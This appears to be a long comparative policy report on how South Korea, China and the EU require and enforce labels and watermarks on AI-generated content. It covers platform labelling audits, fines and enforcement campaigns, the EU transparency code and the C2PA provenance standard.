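Instagram's rise from 14% in March to 82% in September comes from two tests that are not directly comparable. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that the result also depended on the device used to upload a file. For the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 files showing a person walking down a street, posted them from new accounts and checked for labels after 24 hours.

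In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could detect, so missing marks explain few of the failures. Platforms sometimes do not read the metadata field that contains the mark. After the March test, IPTC explained that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they did not read the field that Meta uses. In the September test, TikTok labelled the Meta AI image but X did not.

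In the same test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The signals that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools can read generally survived. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own AI label in the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file without the original metadata or any record of the label.

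Test uploads show what platforms do with new files from known tools. To study what users see, the researchers collected 10,722 posts, mostly with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined a random sample of 500. The posts on risky topics included only 43 deepfakes, so the true labelling rate for similar posts could plausibly be between 20% and 48%. The deepfakes in the full sample, including those from searches for AI content, had a median of 160,000 views.

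The experts counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label. An outsider cannot tell whether the platform had evidence that the experts could not see or had labelled human-made work by mistake.

AI labels may be hard to find even when they are present. On Instagram, viewers could see only 60% of AI labels directly and had to open the post's description to see the rest. On YouTube, they could see 82% directly, and on TikTok and X, 100%.

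For China, reports describe new procedures but give no comparable rates. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the video app Douyin now requires creators to declare AI use and labels suspected content itself if they don't. Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, published a three-step guide for users and reserves the right to add labels. These details come from an AI-generated summary that accompanies the article, so they deserve some caution. The earlier audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review do not cover either app. This evidence therefore cannot show whether China's legal duty produces more labels than the EU's softer approach.

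### Arguments over a duty to check

Platforms are in the best position to inform viewers because every post passes through their systems before anyone sees it. A platform can check a file once, whereas with a public detector each viewer who doubts the file must check it separately. The platform can also label a clip whose maker isn't required to label it or doesn't intend to. The audits suggest that platforms fail to make easy improvements when their efforts are voluntary. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that its results show why nobody should take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

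The objection about error applies mainly to forensic detection. A valid signature in the metadata is strong evidence, whereas software that judges a picture by its appearance will sometimes mislabel real photographs as AI-generated. A legal duty to label can make this problem worse. If the authorities punish a platform for missing labels but not for wrong ones, the platform has a reason to label doubtful cases, which harms photographers whose genuine work is mislabelled.

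The cost of detection is a stronger objection for small platforms than for large ones. Reading standard metadata is relatively cheap, but checking every upload for many companies' watermarks takes computing power and access to their detectors. The Digital Services Act limits its duty to very large platforms, while China's Article 6 contains no exemption for small ones.

A duty to check also means that software inspects everything people post. Reading an AI mark reveals little about a person if the mark contains no personal data and the platform keeps no record of the check. The risk to privacy is greater in China, where the metadata can lead the authorities to a verified account. This helps the police find fraudsters, but it could also help them find political satirists.

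A narrower duty would avoid many of these problems. Platforms would have to read standard marks, show the result and preserve the marks, but would not have to guess whether unmarked files were AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend these three steps and note that some platforms already take them. Platforms would still miss the station picture if its maker had removed the marks.

Since May 2026, YouTube has used an internal system to detect and label AI content. Creators can remove a label that this system adds, but not one based on more reliable signals, such as a standard mark. This policy lets a photographer remove a label wrongly added to real flood images, but it also lets someone who has faked such images and stripped the marks do the same.

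## Supervision and penalties

Suppose the app that made the flooded-station clip adds no label or machine-readable mark to its videos. In South Korea, the science ministry can investigate the company, but a missing label leads to a fine only if the company ignores an order to add one. In China, the internet regulator can summon the company and punish it under several older laws. In the EU, the authorities can fine the company for the missing mark without issuing an order first. For a large company, the maximum European fine is thousands of times the Korean one, but so far China has sanctioned far more companies and users than the EU or South Korea.

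| | South Korea | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main authority | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| What can start a case | Suspicion, a report or a complaint | Inspections, campaigns, reports from the public | The authority's own checks or a complaint |
| Typical first step | Corrective order | Summons and order to rectify | Request for information |
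| Fine for a missing label or mark | Up to 30 million won, after an ignored order | Depends on the law applied | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Other measures | Suspension of the service | Warning, removal from app stores, closure of accounts or websites | Correction or withdrawal of the system |

### South Korea: an order before a fine

In Korea, enforcement begins with a fact-finding investigation under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act. Shin & Kim explain that the science minister can open one after learning of an actual or suspected breach of the transparency duties, or after receiving a report or complaint. The journalist could prompt an investigation by writing to the ministry. If it confirms the breach, Article 40(3) allows the ministry to order the company to correct it. The American law firm Cooley (2026) adds that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service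 that threatens safety.

Article 43 sets the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, and companies risk it for:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI;
- failing to appoint a domestic representative when the law requires one;
- disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

Cooley also lists refusing an inspection, but Shin & Kim's account of the sanctions does not. Neither lists failing to label the output. According to Shin & Kim, a company that breaches the labelling duty gets a corrective order and risks a fine only if it disobeys that order.

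A company that forgets to mention AI in its terms of service can be fined immediately, while one that releases thousands of realistic videos without a logo first gets a chance to add it. This is odd, because the missing logo is more likely to deceive someone. One possible justification is that companies can easily tell whether they have given advance notice, whereas the form of a label depends on non-binding guidelines. An order tells the company exactly what to change before it risks a fine.

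### The Korean grace period

The ministry has generally suspended investigations and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, and Shin & Kim count corrective orders among the suspended measures. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported a stricter original plan in September 2025, under which the government would delay fines but use corrective orders and administrative guidance in the meantime.

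The ministry will still investigate in very exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. An app that produces unlabelled sexual deepfakes of real people might qualify. The flooded-station clip almost certainly would not, unless the false alarm led to a death.

As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension. It may not formally need one, because it promised "at least" a year and set no end date. Companies therefore cannot be sure whether investigations will start on 23 January 2027.

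So far, the ministry has mainly advised companies on the Act. According to the International Trade Administration, it runs a help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association, where companies can ask about their own products. The desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, eight months after the Act took effect, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Transparency was the most common subject, with 212 enquiries (46%), and another 117 asked whether a system counts as high-impact AI.

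A lawyer quoted by 조 blames part of the confusion on a mismatch between the guidelines, which distinguish visible labels from invisible marks, and the Act, which does not. The extra notice that must accompany an invisible mark also makes that option less attractive. The lawyer would give the marking duty to model developers, which have the technical means to add such marks.

The National Assembly is considering a similar change. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the opposition lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo, would require developers to add a machine-readable mark and service providers to add a label that users can recognise. Another, from Kim Woo-young of the governing party and 16 other lawmakers, would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Ahn's proposal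 matters for enforcement because the ministry needs to know which company to send an order to. In late September, a committee was still examining a bill to divide the duties in this way.

In October, the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 revisions to the Act, the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported. One complaint was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI services for customers. The labelling duty already exempts internal use, so this complaint probably applies more to other duties.

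### China: penalties from other laws

Under Article 13 of the Labelling Measures, the authorities responsible for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting handle violations, each applying the laws in its own field. The four agencies that issued the Measures cover these fields. According to Caixin Global, they are the internet regulator, the ministries in charge of industry and of public security, and the national broadcasting authority. The English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China text shows that the accompanying notice went to the corresponding offices in every province. These local offices do much of the supervision.

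The penalty depends on which law the authority applies:

- The Interim Measures for generative AI services refer first to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those contain no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.
- The Cybersecurity Law allows fines and the closure of websites and apps. Since 1 January 2026, an amended version has provided for fines of up to 10 million yuan (a little over €1 million) when a company's failure to deal with prohibited content has especially serious consequences.
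- The law on public security penalties allows the police to detain people for up to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours or false reports of disasters.

A missing label alone would probably not justify the largest fine under the Cybersecurity Law. However, the person who posted the flooded-station clip could face police action because the clip is a false report of a disaster. A label would then help mainly as evidence that the person did not mean to deceive anyone.

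Platforms can also penalize users under their own rules by deleting posts and closing accounts, and the regulator includes these measures in its campaign results. An ordinary user is therefore more likely to lose an account than to be fined by a government agency.

### Chinese campaigns and cases since September 2025

The regulator ran a three-month campaign against AI misuse from April 2025, before the labelling rules took effect. It has since published figures for several more campaigns.

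| Date of results | Action | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | Campaign against unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised; more than 543,000 items removed |
| 28 April 2026 | Case against three ByteDance services | No amounts published |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse campaign, first phase | More than 14,000 AI products, 26,000 accounts and 6 million items |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse campaign, second phase | More than 2,400 websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million items |

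The February campaign dealt directly with missing labels. TechNode (2026) reports that the penalised accounts had published fabricated stories, impersonated public figures or invented incidents. The authorities removed an average of about 40 items per penalised account, which suggests that they focused on frequent posters. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) dates the announcement to 12 February and says it concluded investigations into several platforms.

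#### The ByteDance case

The April case is the clearest example of the authorities punishing a company for poor labelling. It concerned three apps belonging to ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok: Jianying (a video editor known abroad as CapCut), Maoxiang (an app for chatting with AI characters) and Jimeng AI (an image and video generator also called Dreamina). Reuters reported that the regulator found they had not effectively implemented the required labels. The authorities summoned the companies, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible.

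According to TechNode, the regulator based the case on the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures. It therefore treats inadequate labelling as a breach even without proof that a video deceived anyone. The statement gave no details of the penalties, so they cannot be compared with European or Korean fines. Three ByteDance services still failed to comply almost eight months after the rules took effect, although the company had more money and technical staff for compliance than most.

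#### The two-phase campaign against AI misuse

The larger campaign, which also began in April 2026, covered much more than labels. *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, lists weak labelling among the targets of the first phase, along with unregistered AI models, poor safety filters and "data poisoning", in which people plant false or harmful material for AI systems to learn from. The authorities also took more than 1,300 AI-related products off sale and removed nine open-source datasets.

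The local office in Jiangsu province opened a reporting channel for five kinds of violation, including missing labels. Guangdong's office combined automated searches with manual checks, visits and summonses. Huawei's app store added a special check of labelling and registration, making its duty under Article 7 a routine step before publication.

The second phase focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Its totals in 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) don't include those of the first phase, since they are lower for both content and AI products. Together, the two sets of totals come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, though some accounts may appear in both.

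In its statement on the second phase, the regulator described accounts that had posted AI-made disaster scenes and rescue pictures, and others that had put public figures' faces into vulgar dance videos or rewritten classic novels with absurd plots. It listed warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for AI services that refused to correct violations. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, chatbot services such as Doubao and Qwen had improved their compliance with the labelling rules.

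These figures show that the Chinese authorities act often, but do not measure how well labelling works. Most of the removed content may have been illegal with or without a label, and the regulator does not publish a separate count of labelling breaches for the two phases. The total amount of unlabelled AI content is also unknown, so nobody can calculate what share the authorities find. The figures also come from the agency that runs the campaigns.

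OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Chinese authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts by early May. This figure is less certain because the summary is AI-generated and the number is more than seven times the one from February. It may combine several campaigns or include accounts that the platforms closed on their own.

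#### Police cases

The police handle cases in which false content harms someone or causes alarm. In August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Henan province who used AI to make a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

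In one case, a man in Jiangsu falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and the police treated the claim as a harmful rumour. Penalties for missing labels cannot deal with this kind of deception, because a real video needs no AI label. Reliable signed metadata could help the company prove that the footage came from a camera.

### The European Union: many authorities, one ceiling

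In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50 of the AI Act. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. An authority can ask the provider for documents and test results, order it to correct the system and, if necessary, restrict the system or remove it from the market.

Article 75 also gives the AI Office supervisory powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and its underlying model. If a firm builds a video app on another company's model, a national authority is normally responsible. National authorities also supervise deployers, such as an advertising agency that publishes an unlabelled deepfake.

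Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Even after designation, an authority that wants to challenge a weak watermark needs specialists who can test it, and the EU Code sets no threshold a watermark must meet. Enforcement will therefore probably differ widely between countries in the first years, even though the law is the same everywhere.

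Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the limit is the lower amount. According to Jarovsky, the lower limit also applies to small mid-caps, companies somewhat above the usual limits for small and medium-sized firms, when they breach the marking duty. When deciding on a fine, authorities must consider factors listed in Article 99, such as the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the company's size and whether it acted deliberately.

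Under the rule for larger companies, the maximum fine is highest relative to turnover just above the limit for small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €200 million that does not qualify as a small mid-cap can be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The percentage falls as turnover grows, and is 3% from €500 million upwards. Among the largest companies, Meta had revenue of $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). If it earned the same in all four quarters, its maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

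Very large platforms can face a separate fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act. This fine could apply if a platform failed to deal with the systemic risks of deepfakes, but a few unlabelled posts would not be enough to show this. The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 concerned the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, not AI labels.

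Public enforcement of Article 50 has barely begun. Jarovsky's overview of 2 December, the day the grace period for older systems ended, describes the possible fines but mentions no enforcement case. Even if an authority had opened an investigation in August, it would have had only four months to gather evidence and hear from the company.

### What signing the EU Code changes

The practical benefit of signing the EU Code is greater consistency between countries, but signing does not reduce the maximum fine or give a company immunity. PPC Land notes that different national authorities assess non-signatories' measures individually. A company that has not signed could persuade the French authority that its watermark is adequate and still have to explain it again in Germany.

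The European Commission lets companies sign the Code's section for providers, its section for deployers or both, but they must accept every commitment in a section they sign. A senior executive with authority to bind the company signs the form. The company can withdraw later with a letter from an executive of the same rank, but it then loses the benefits of the Code. A company that finds one commitment too expensive must therefore meet it anyway, leave the section or risk an authority noticing the failure.

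Companies without a duty under Article 50(2), such as model developers and suppliers of watermarking tools, can also sign the section for providers. This may help their customers, who can then buy a model or tool designed to follow the Code.

CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about half of the initial signatories were small or recently founded companies. Besides the best-known AI companies, the providers included Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and Synthesia. The deployers included Getty Images, Iberdrola, Lenovo and Lufthansa. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, and the totals for each section imply that 56 of them had signed both.

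CADE names only some of the signatories, so a company's absence from its list does not mean that it refused to sign. The most notable change of position was by Meta, which in July 2025 had declined to sign a different EU code, on general-purpose AI models, because of legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act. On 28 July 2026, four days after Google, Meta announced that it was signing the transparency code.

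Google and Meta both signed the Code with reservations. Google warned that more regulatory complexity could harm Europe's competitiveness, and Meta warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". Signing commits the companies to follow the Code but also gives them a say in its development. Signatories were invited to join two task forces from September 2026, where they can exchange experience and comment on how the Code works in practice.

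### The same breach at two companies

The table compares the highest fines for two companies that fail to mark or label their output. It assumes that the smaller company qualifies as a small or medium-sized firm and does not belong to a larger group. The Korean fine applies only if the company has first ignored a corrective order. The table also assumes an exchange rate of 1,750 won to the euro, and a rate 10% higher or lower would change the Korean amount by less than €2,000.

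| | Turnover of €2 billion | Turnover of €10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | €60 million | €300,000 |
| EU rule | Higher of €15 million and 3% | Lower of €15 million and 3% |
| Maximum EU fine | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Maximum Korean fine | About €17,100 | About €17,100 |
| Korean fine as a share of turnover | About 0.0009% | About 0.17% |

The larger company takes in €17,100 in about four and a half minutes, and the smaller one in about 15 hours. The maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of turnover for each company. Without the more lenient rule for small firms, the smaller company could face a fine of €15 million, one and a half times its annual turnover.

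China's penalties do not fit into the table because the Labelling Measures set no amount and the penalty depends on which law applies and how serious the case is. A long suspension or removal from app stores would probably cost the larger company far more than a fine of 10 million yuan.

### Are the Korean penalties too weak?

Large companies have little financial reason to fear a Korean fine. A permanent logo on every realistic video could annoy customers and cost a company more in lost business than the €17,100 fine. A company that cares only about money could also wait for a corrective order, because it faces no fine for the period before one. Even after the grace period, the labelling duty would then mainly require companies to obey the ministry once it has found a breach.

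KoreaTechDesk points out that smaller overseas app developers fall below the thresholds for a domestic representative and remain beyond the practical reach of Korean enforcement. They have the same labelling duty as Korean companies, but the ministry has nobody in Korea it can easily serve with an order. Korean start-ups could therefore pay to comply with a rule that some of their competitors ignore.

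At an event in Seoul in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, criticised the Act for leaving unclear who has which duties. Kang also found the procedures for establishing liability and compensating victims inadequate when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A higher fine would not fix either problem, because the money would go to the state rather than to victims, and a company could still argue that the duty belonged to someone else.

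The ministry argues that companies need help before punishment. A spokesperson told KoreaTechDesk that the government's priority was "a smooth transition, not enforcement", and the ministry calls the labelling rules a minimum safeguard. The evidence supports a transition. Almost no start-ups felt ready in December 2025, and enquiries to the help desk show that companies still did not understand the labelling rules in September. If the ministry had issued fines from the first day, many would have gone to companies that had tried to comply but misread non-binding guidelines.

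Some critics think the Act is already too strict. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned that broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation, and it wanted lawmakers to narrow the definitions. Large fines would make such flaws more costly, since a company could pay heavily for breaching a duty that should not have applied to it.

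Companies also face pressures besides the maximum fine. A corrective order can require expensive changes to a product, and bad publicity can drive away customers. The ByteDance case in China likewise began with a summons and an order to rectify. The fine itself can still be significant for a small Korean start-up, since 30 million won may be most of an engineer's annual salary.

These arguments justify a grace period better than they justify a flat maximum. Confusion about the rules should decline as the ministry answers questions and the National Assembly settles who must label what, but the gap between the fine and a large company's income will remain. The ministry could seek stronger penalties without punishing start-ups for honest mistakes. It could continue to give guidance first while asking lawmakers for a maximum that rises with turnover, with a lower limit for small firms as in the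 EU. It could also ask for fines without a prior order in clear cases, such as when a company deliberately removes the labels from realistic videos.

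## How far the rules are converging

Regulatory convergence means that rules in different jurisdictions become more alike over time. It would be a small example if South Korea raised its fines towards the European level. Testing for convergence requires a starting date, because rules that look similar today may have been just as similar years ago. In January 2023, China's deep synthesis rules had just taken effect, the EU AI Act was still a proposal, and Korean lawmakers were debating their first AI bills.

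Rules can be interoperable without converging, if one product can work under all of them. For example, a laptop charger that accepts both 110 and 230 volts works on different electricity grids, although the grids have never converged on one voltage.

Since 2023, the three jurisdictions' legal instruments have become much more similar, and their technical formats slightly more similar. Their aims and enforcement still differ almost as much as before.

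### Aims

All three governments want people to be able to recognise AI content. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, called labelling an international norm in 2025. Jin cited the EU AI Act, an Australian consultation response, a British bill and several American proposals. Most of these were not law, and the Australian example is now much weaker. Australia confirmed in December 2025 that it would rely on existing laws and voluntary guidance, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling*, an overview by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia.

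The purpose clauses barely distinguish the three laws, since each mentions both developing AI and protecting people. What officials expect labels to achieve distinguishes the laws more clearly.

In China, an official of the internet regulator said that the Labelling Measures should make clear which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. Viewers mainly need to know the first, while the other two help investigators. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, likewise gives the purposes as curbing false and harmful information and making content traceable. On 14 March 2025, the day regulators released the Measures, police announced eight days' detention for a user surnamed Xu, who had used AI to write a rumour about a celebrity's gambling losses. A company code and a content number would help investigators in such a case even if readers never saw them.

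The EU presents disclosure as a duty to the audience. When the final EU Code appeared, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans "have the right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice to help label content*. A mark with this purpose has to identify the content as artificial but need not be traceable to the person who made it.

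In Korea, disclosure is a basic safeguard within an industrial policy. The official table of contents of the AI Framework Act from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists 46 articles, 17 of them in the chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry. Only Article 31 concerns transparency. Choi (2025), in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, describes the act as combining minimal regulation with promotion to make the country a leader in AI. This priority helps explain why Korea exempts business users, lets companies choose between marks and keeps fines low.

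These differences have barely narrowed. The clearest sign of convergence is the Korean presidential council's proposal to protect "affected persons" as well as users, which would make protecting viewers part of the law's purpose, as it is in the EU.

### Legal instruments

The rules have converged most since 2023 on the duty to disclose AI content. In January 2023, only China had a general, binding duty of this kind. By August 2026, South Korea and the European Union had one too, and all three jurisdictions had a more detailed document on how to comply.

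The detailed rules are still binding only in China, which is also alone in giving platforms and private individuals labelling duties of their own.

Any further convergence will probably come from Korea, because its law is the least settled. BowerGroupAsia found no major changes to China's core labelling rules since September 2025, and the EU's amendment of July 2026 changed only the timetable for the marking duty. Korean lawmakers are considering bills to divide the labelling work and to exempt simple editing, and both changes would bring Korea's Act closer to the EU's.

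Other Korean proposals resemble China's rules. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told DigitalToday that the law leaves out platforms such as YouTube and suggested adding "distributors" to it. Lee also criticised the lack of any basis for sanctioning users who delete a deepfake's watermark. China's rules already cover both points, in Articles 6 and 10. Korea could therefore end up closer to the EU on who must mark content but closer to China on obligations after publication.

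### Technical formats

All three regimes work with visible labels, metadata and watermarks, but software that reads the Chinese metadata entry looks for different information from software that reads C2PA. China's standards committee moved closer to European practice in August 2025, when it published its optional guide to signing metadata. On text, the EU then moved further from China, which still only encourages watermarks. Earlier drafts of the EU Code offered a provenance certificate as an alternative to a text watermark, but the final version of June 2026 dropped that option, PPC Land reports.

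The rules also share some gaps. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) points out that neither the EU AI Act nor China's Labelling Measures requires companies to test detection across languages, types of cultural content or demographic groups. A company could test its text watermark thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Korean.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) makes the related criticism that Article 50 requires neither a shared test protocol nor an independent audit, and warns that marking could become a "compliance ritual". The lack of these requirements makes it cheaper to sell one product in several markets, but it does not help a detector in one country read a mark from another.

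### Enforcement

The three jurisdictions differ most in enforcement. China punished three ByteDance services in April 2026, while the EU has no known case under Article 50 and Korea has suspended most investigations. Part of this gap is due to timing, and it may narrow in 2027, once the Korean grace period can end and European authorities have had time to complete an investigation.

The gap in fines will remain unless Korea changes its law. Lee recommends higher Korean penalties and a phased timetable like the EU's, which would bring the two laws closer. Lee compares the Korean maximum with a European one of €35 million, but that figure applies to banned AI practices. The EU maximum for a missing label or mark is less than half that amount.

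China's and Korea's enforcement procedures are closer to each other than either is to the EU's, because both usually begin with an order to correct the problem. However, the Chinese regulator can add penalties immediately.

### Did South Korea copy Article 50?

One explanation for the similarities is the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. As *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises it, the EU exports its rules because its market is large and its standards are strict. Companies adopt those standards elsewhere to save costs, and other governments may copy them.

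The wording of Article 31 suggests some copying. Like Article 50, it combines a notice about the use of AI, a duty for generated output and a stricter duty for realistic output. The exception for art is the closest match. According to Chambers's summary, Korean businesses may give the notice in a way that does not hinder the work's "display or appreciation", while Article 50(4) asks for disclosure that does not hamper the work's "display or enjoyment". The similar wording probably has a common source, though the drafters could have arrived at it separately.

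The rest of the wording is less similar. Article 31 does not require a machine-readable mark, has no rule for public-interest text and places all its duties on AI business operators. Its requirement to give notice of AI use also covers high-impact systems that generate no content. The Korean drafters seem to have adopted the outline of the European article but not its division of duties.

The drafting history allows for both foreign and domestic influence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* traces the law back to a 2021 bill. A parliamentary subcommittee merged 20 later bills in November 2024, four months after the EU published its final text, so the drafters had time to consult it.

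Korean lawmakers had proposed labels well before that. According to Asia Business Daily's *Watermarking AI-Generated Content Mandatory in US and EU... What About Korea?*, Lee Sang-heon introduced a labelling bill in May 2023 and Kim Seung-soo another in December. The article, from February 2024, presented the EU and the United States as ahead of Korea, so foreign rules were already part of the debate as a reason to hurry.

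Specialists disagree about how much the EU influenced South Korea's AI Basic Act. Choi writes that the Act drew on international discussions, including the EU AI Act, but took its own approach. An analysis published by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds similar articles in a Canadian bill, so the EU was not the only possible model. Andrews quotes the consultant Seth Hays in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. Hays sees no Brussels effect because the Act responds to immediate Korean concerns. Lawmakers passed the Act during a seven-month crackdown on explicit deepfakes in the country.

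Hays's argument explains why Korea wanted a labelling rule, but not why the rule resembles Article 50. A government can act for domestic reasons and still borrow wording from a foreign law to save time.

Borrowing from the EU cannot explain the Chinese rules. Zilan Qian points out in the ocpl analysis that China has required prominent labels on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality since 1 January 2020. The European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021.

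### The same technology, a limited choice of remedies

South Korea, China and the EU may also have reached similar rules independently because they faced the same problem. Lawmakers can require a visible label on an AI-generated picture, a signal hidden in it or a record stored with it, and they would choose from these options even if they had never read each other's laws.

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 American and EU policy documents, most of them published between January 2022 and January 2025, and found little agreement among policymakers on goals, concerns or legislative approaches. Of the 43 legislative texts, 36 were bills that failed. The technology seems to have led policymakers to consider labelling, but not to agree on what a law should require.

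India has also required prominent labels and permanent metadata or identifiers since 20 February 2026, though BowerGroupAsia notes that the government dropped a draft requirement for labels to cover 10% of an image. California adds requirements for public detection tools and, from 2028, for cameras that let users record where a picture came from, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The combination of labels and metadata is therefore spreading more widely than any single format.

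### Companies that use one marking system everywhere

Products can become more alike across countries even where the laws differ. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, so Korean users receive a mark that Korean law does not require, while OpenAI limits ChatGPT's text watermark to the EU.

For images, cooperation between companies may matter more than any law. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in using Google's SynthID watermark. If Kakao, one of Korea's largest internet companies, marks its images with SynthID, the same kind of detector could work for Korean, American and European products, although only the EU Code calls for a watermark.

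A company can also adapt its labels to each market, as ByteDance has done. According to Qian, its Chinese image generator Jimeng AI puts visible labels on free users' output and offers paying users copies without them, while its overseas service Seedance 2.0 left out the visible label by default. Qian wrote before Article 50 applied, so the European version may have changed since.

The European Commission published an early list of the EU Code's signatories, with 95 entries for providers and 192 for deployers. Lenovo signed both sections, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Kakao, Naver, Samsung and Tencent do not appear under those names. The list has grown since, and companies can follow the Code without signing it. Still, the early list gives little evidence that Asian AI companies had adopted the Code as their common standard.

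A company may use a European mark abroad simply because one system is cheaper than three, so its choice does not show that other governments share European aims. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* objects to accounts of the Brussels effect that treat compliance as approval.

### International standards and mutual recognition

C2PA is the nearest thing to a common format, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that it is not a government or international standard. An industry-led coalition writes the specifications and runs a product certification programme. Some of C2PA's components already follow international standards. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), C2PA packs its signed record into a container defined by ISO/IEC 19566-5.

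ISO is also working on a standard for the records themselves, ISO 22144. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (May 2026) describes the standard as a draft and argues that Article 50 in practice points towards C2PA and ISO 22144. A finished ISO standard could matter most outside Europe and the United States. A government may find it easier to adopt a standard that its own national body helped to write than to prescribe a specification from an industry coalition.

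The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works with the standards bodies ISO and IEC on AI and multimedia authenticity. In July 2025, they published an overview of existing standards. Such an overview can reveal gaps and duplication, but it does not oblige any country to accept a particular mark.

Technical work on C2PA also aims to connect metadata with watermarks. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes the mechanism in version 2.4 of the specification, called a soft binding. Suppose a platform deletes the signed record from the picture of the flooded station:

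1. A reader's software finds a watermark in the picture and extracts an identifier from it.
2. The software sends the identifier to an online repository.
3. If the repository holds the original record, it returns a copy.

A fingerprint computed from the picture can replace a watermark. Either way, the provider must have stored the record beforehand, so the mechanism can recover a Chinese metadata entry only if Chinese companies take part.

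*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that China's domestic regulation depends on a complex set of national standards, while its representatives also participate extensively in ISO/IEC work. Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's national centre for responding to cyber incidents, presented the Labelling Measures as a "Chinese solution" for international AI governance. This suggests that China wants to influence other countries' rules, not that it plans to replace its own format with C2PA.

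Korea has left room to follow international standards. Article 14 of the AI Basic Act concerns standardisation, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) lists the spread of international standards among the tasks of a planned policy centre.

The three jurisdictions do not appear to have mutual recognition of AI labels, under which each would accept a label or mark that complies with another's rules. The Labelling Measures, Article 31 and Article 50 do not provide for it. Korea comes closest in practice because it lets a company use a C2PA record as the mark on an exported cartoon, but this option is open to everyone and does not depend on reciprocal treatment.

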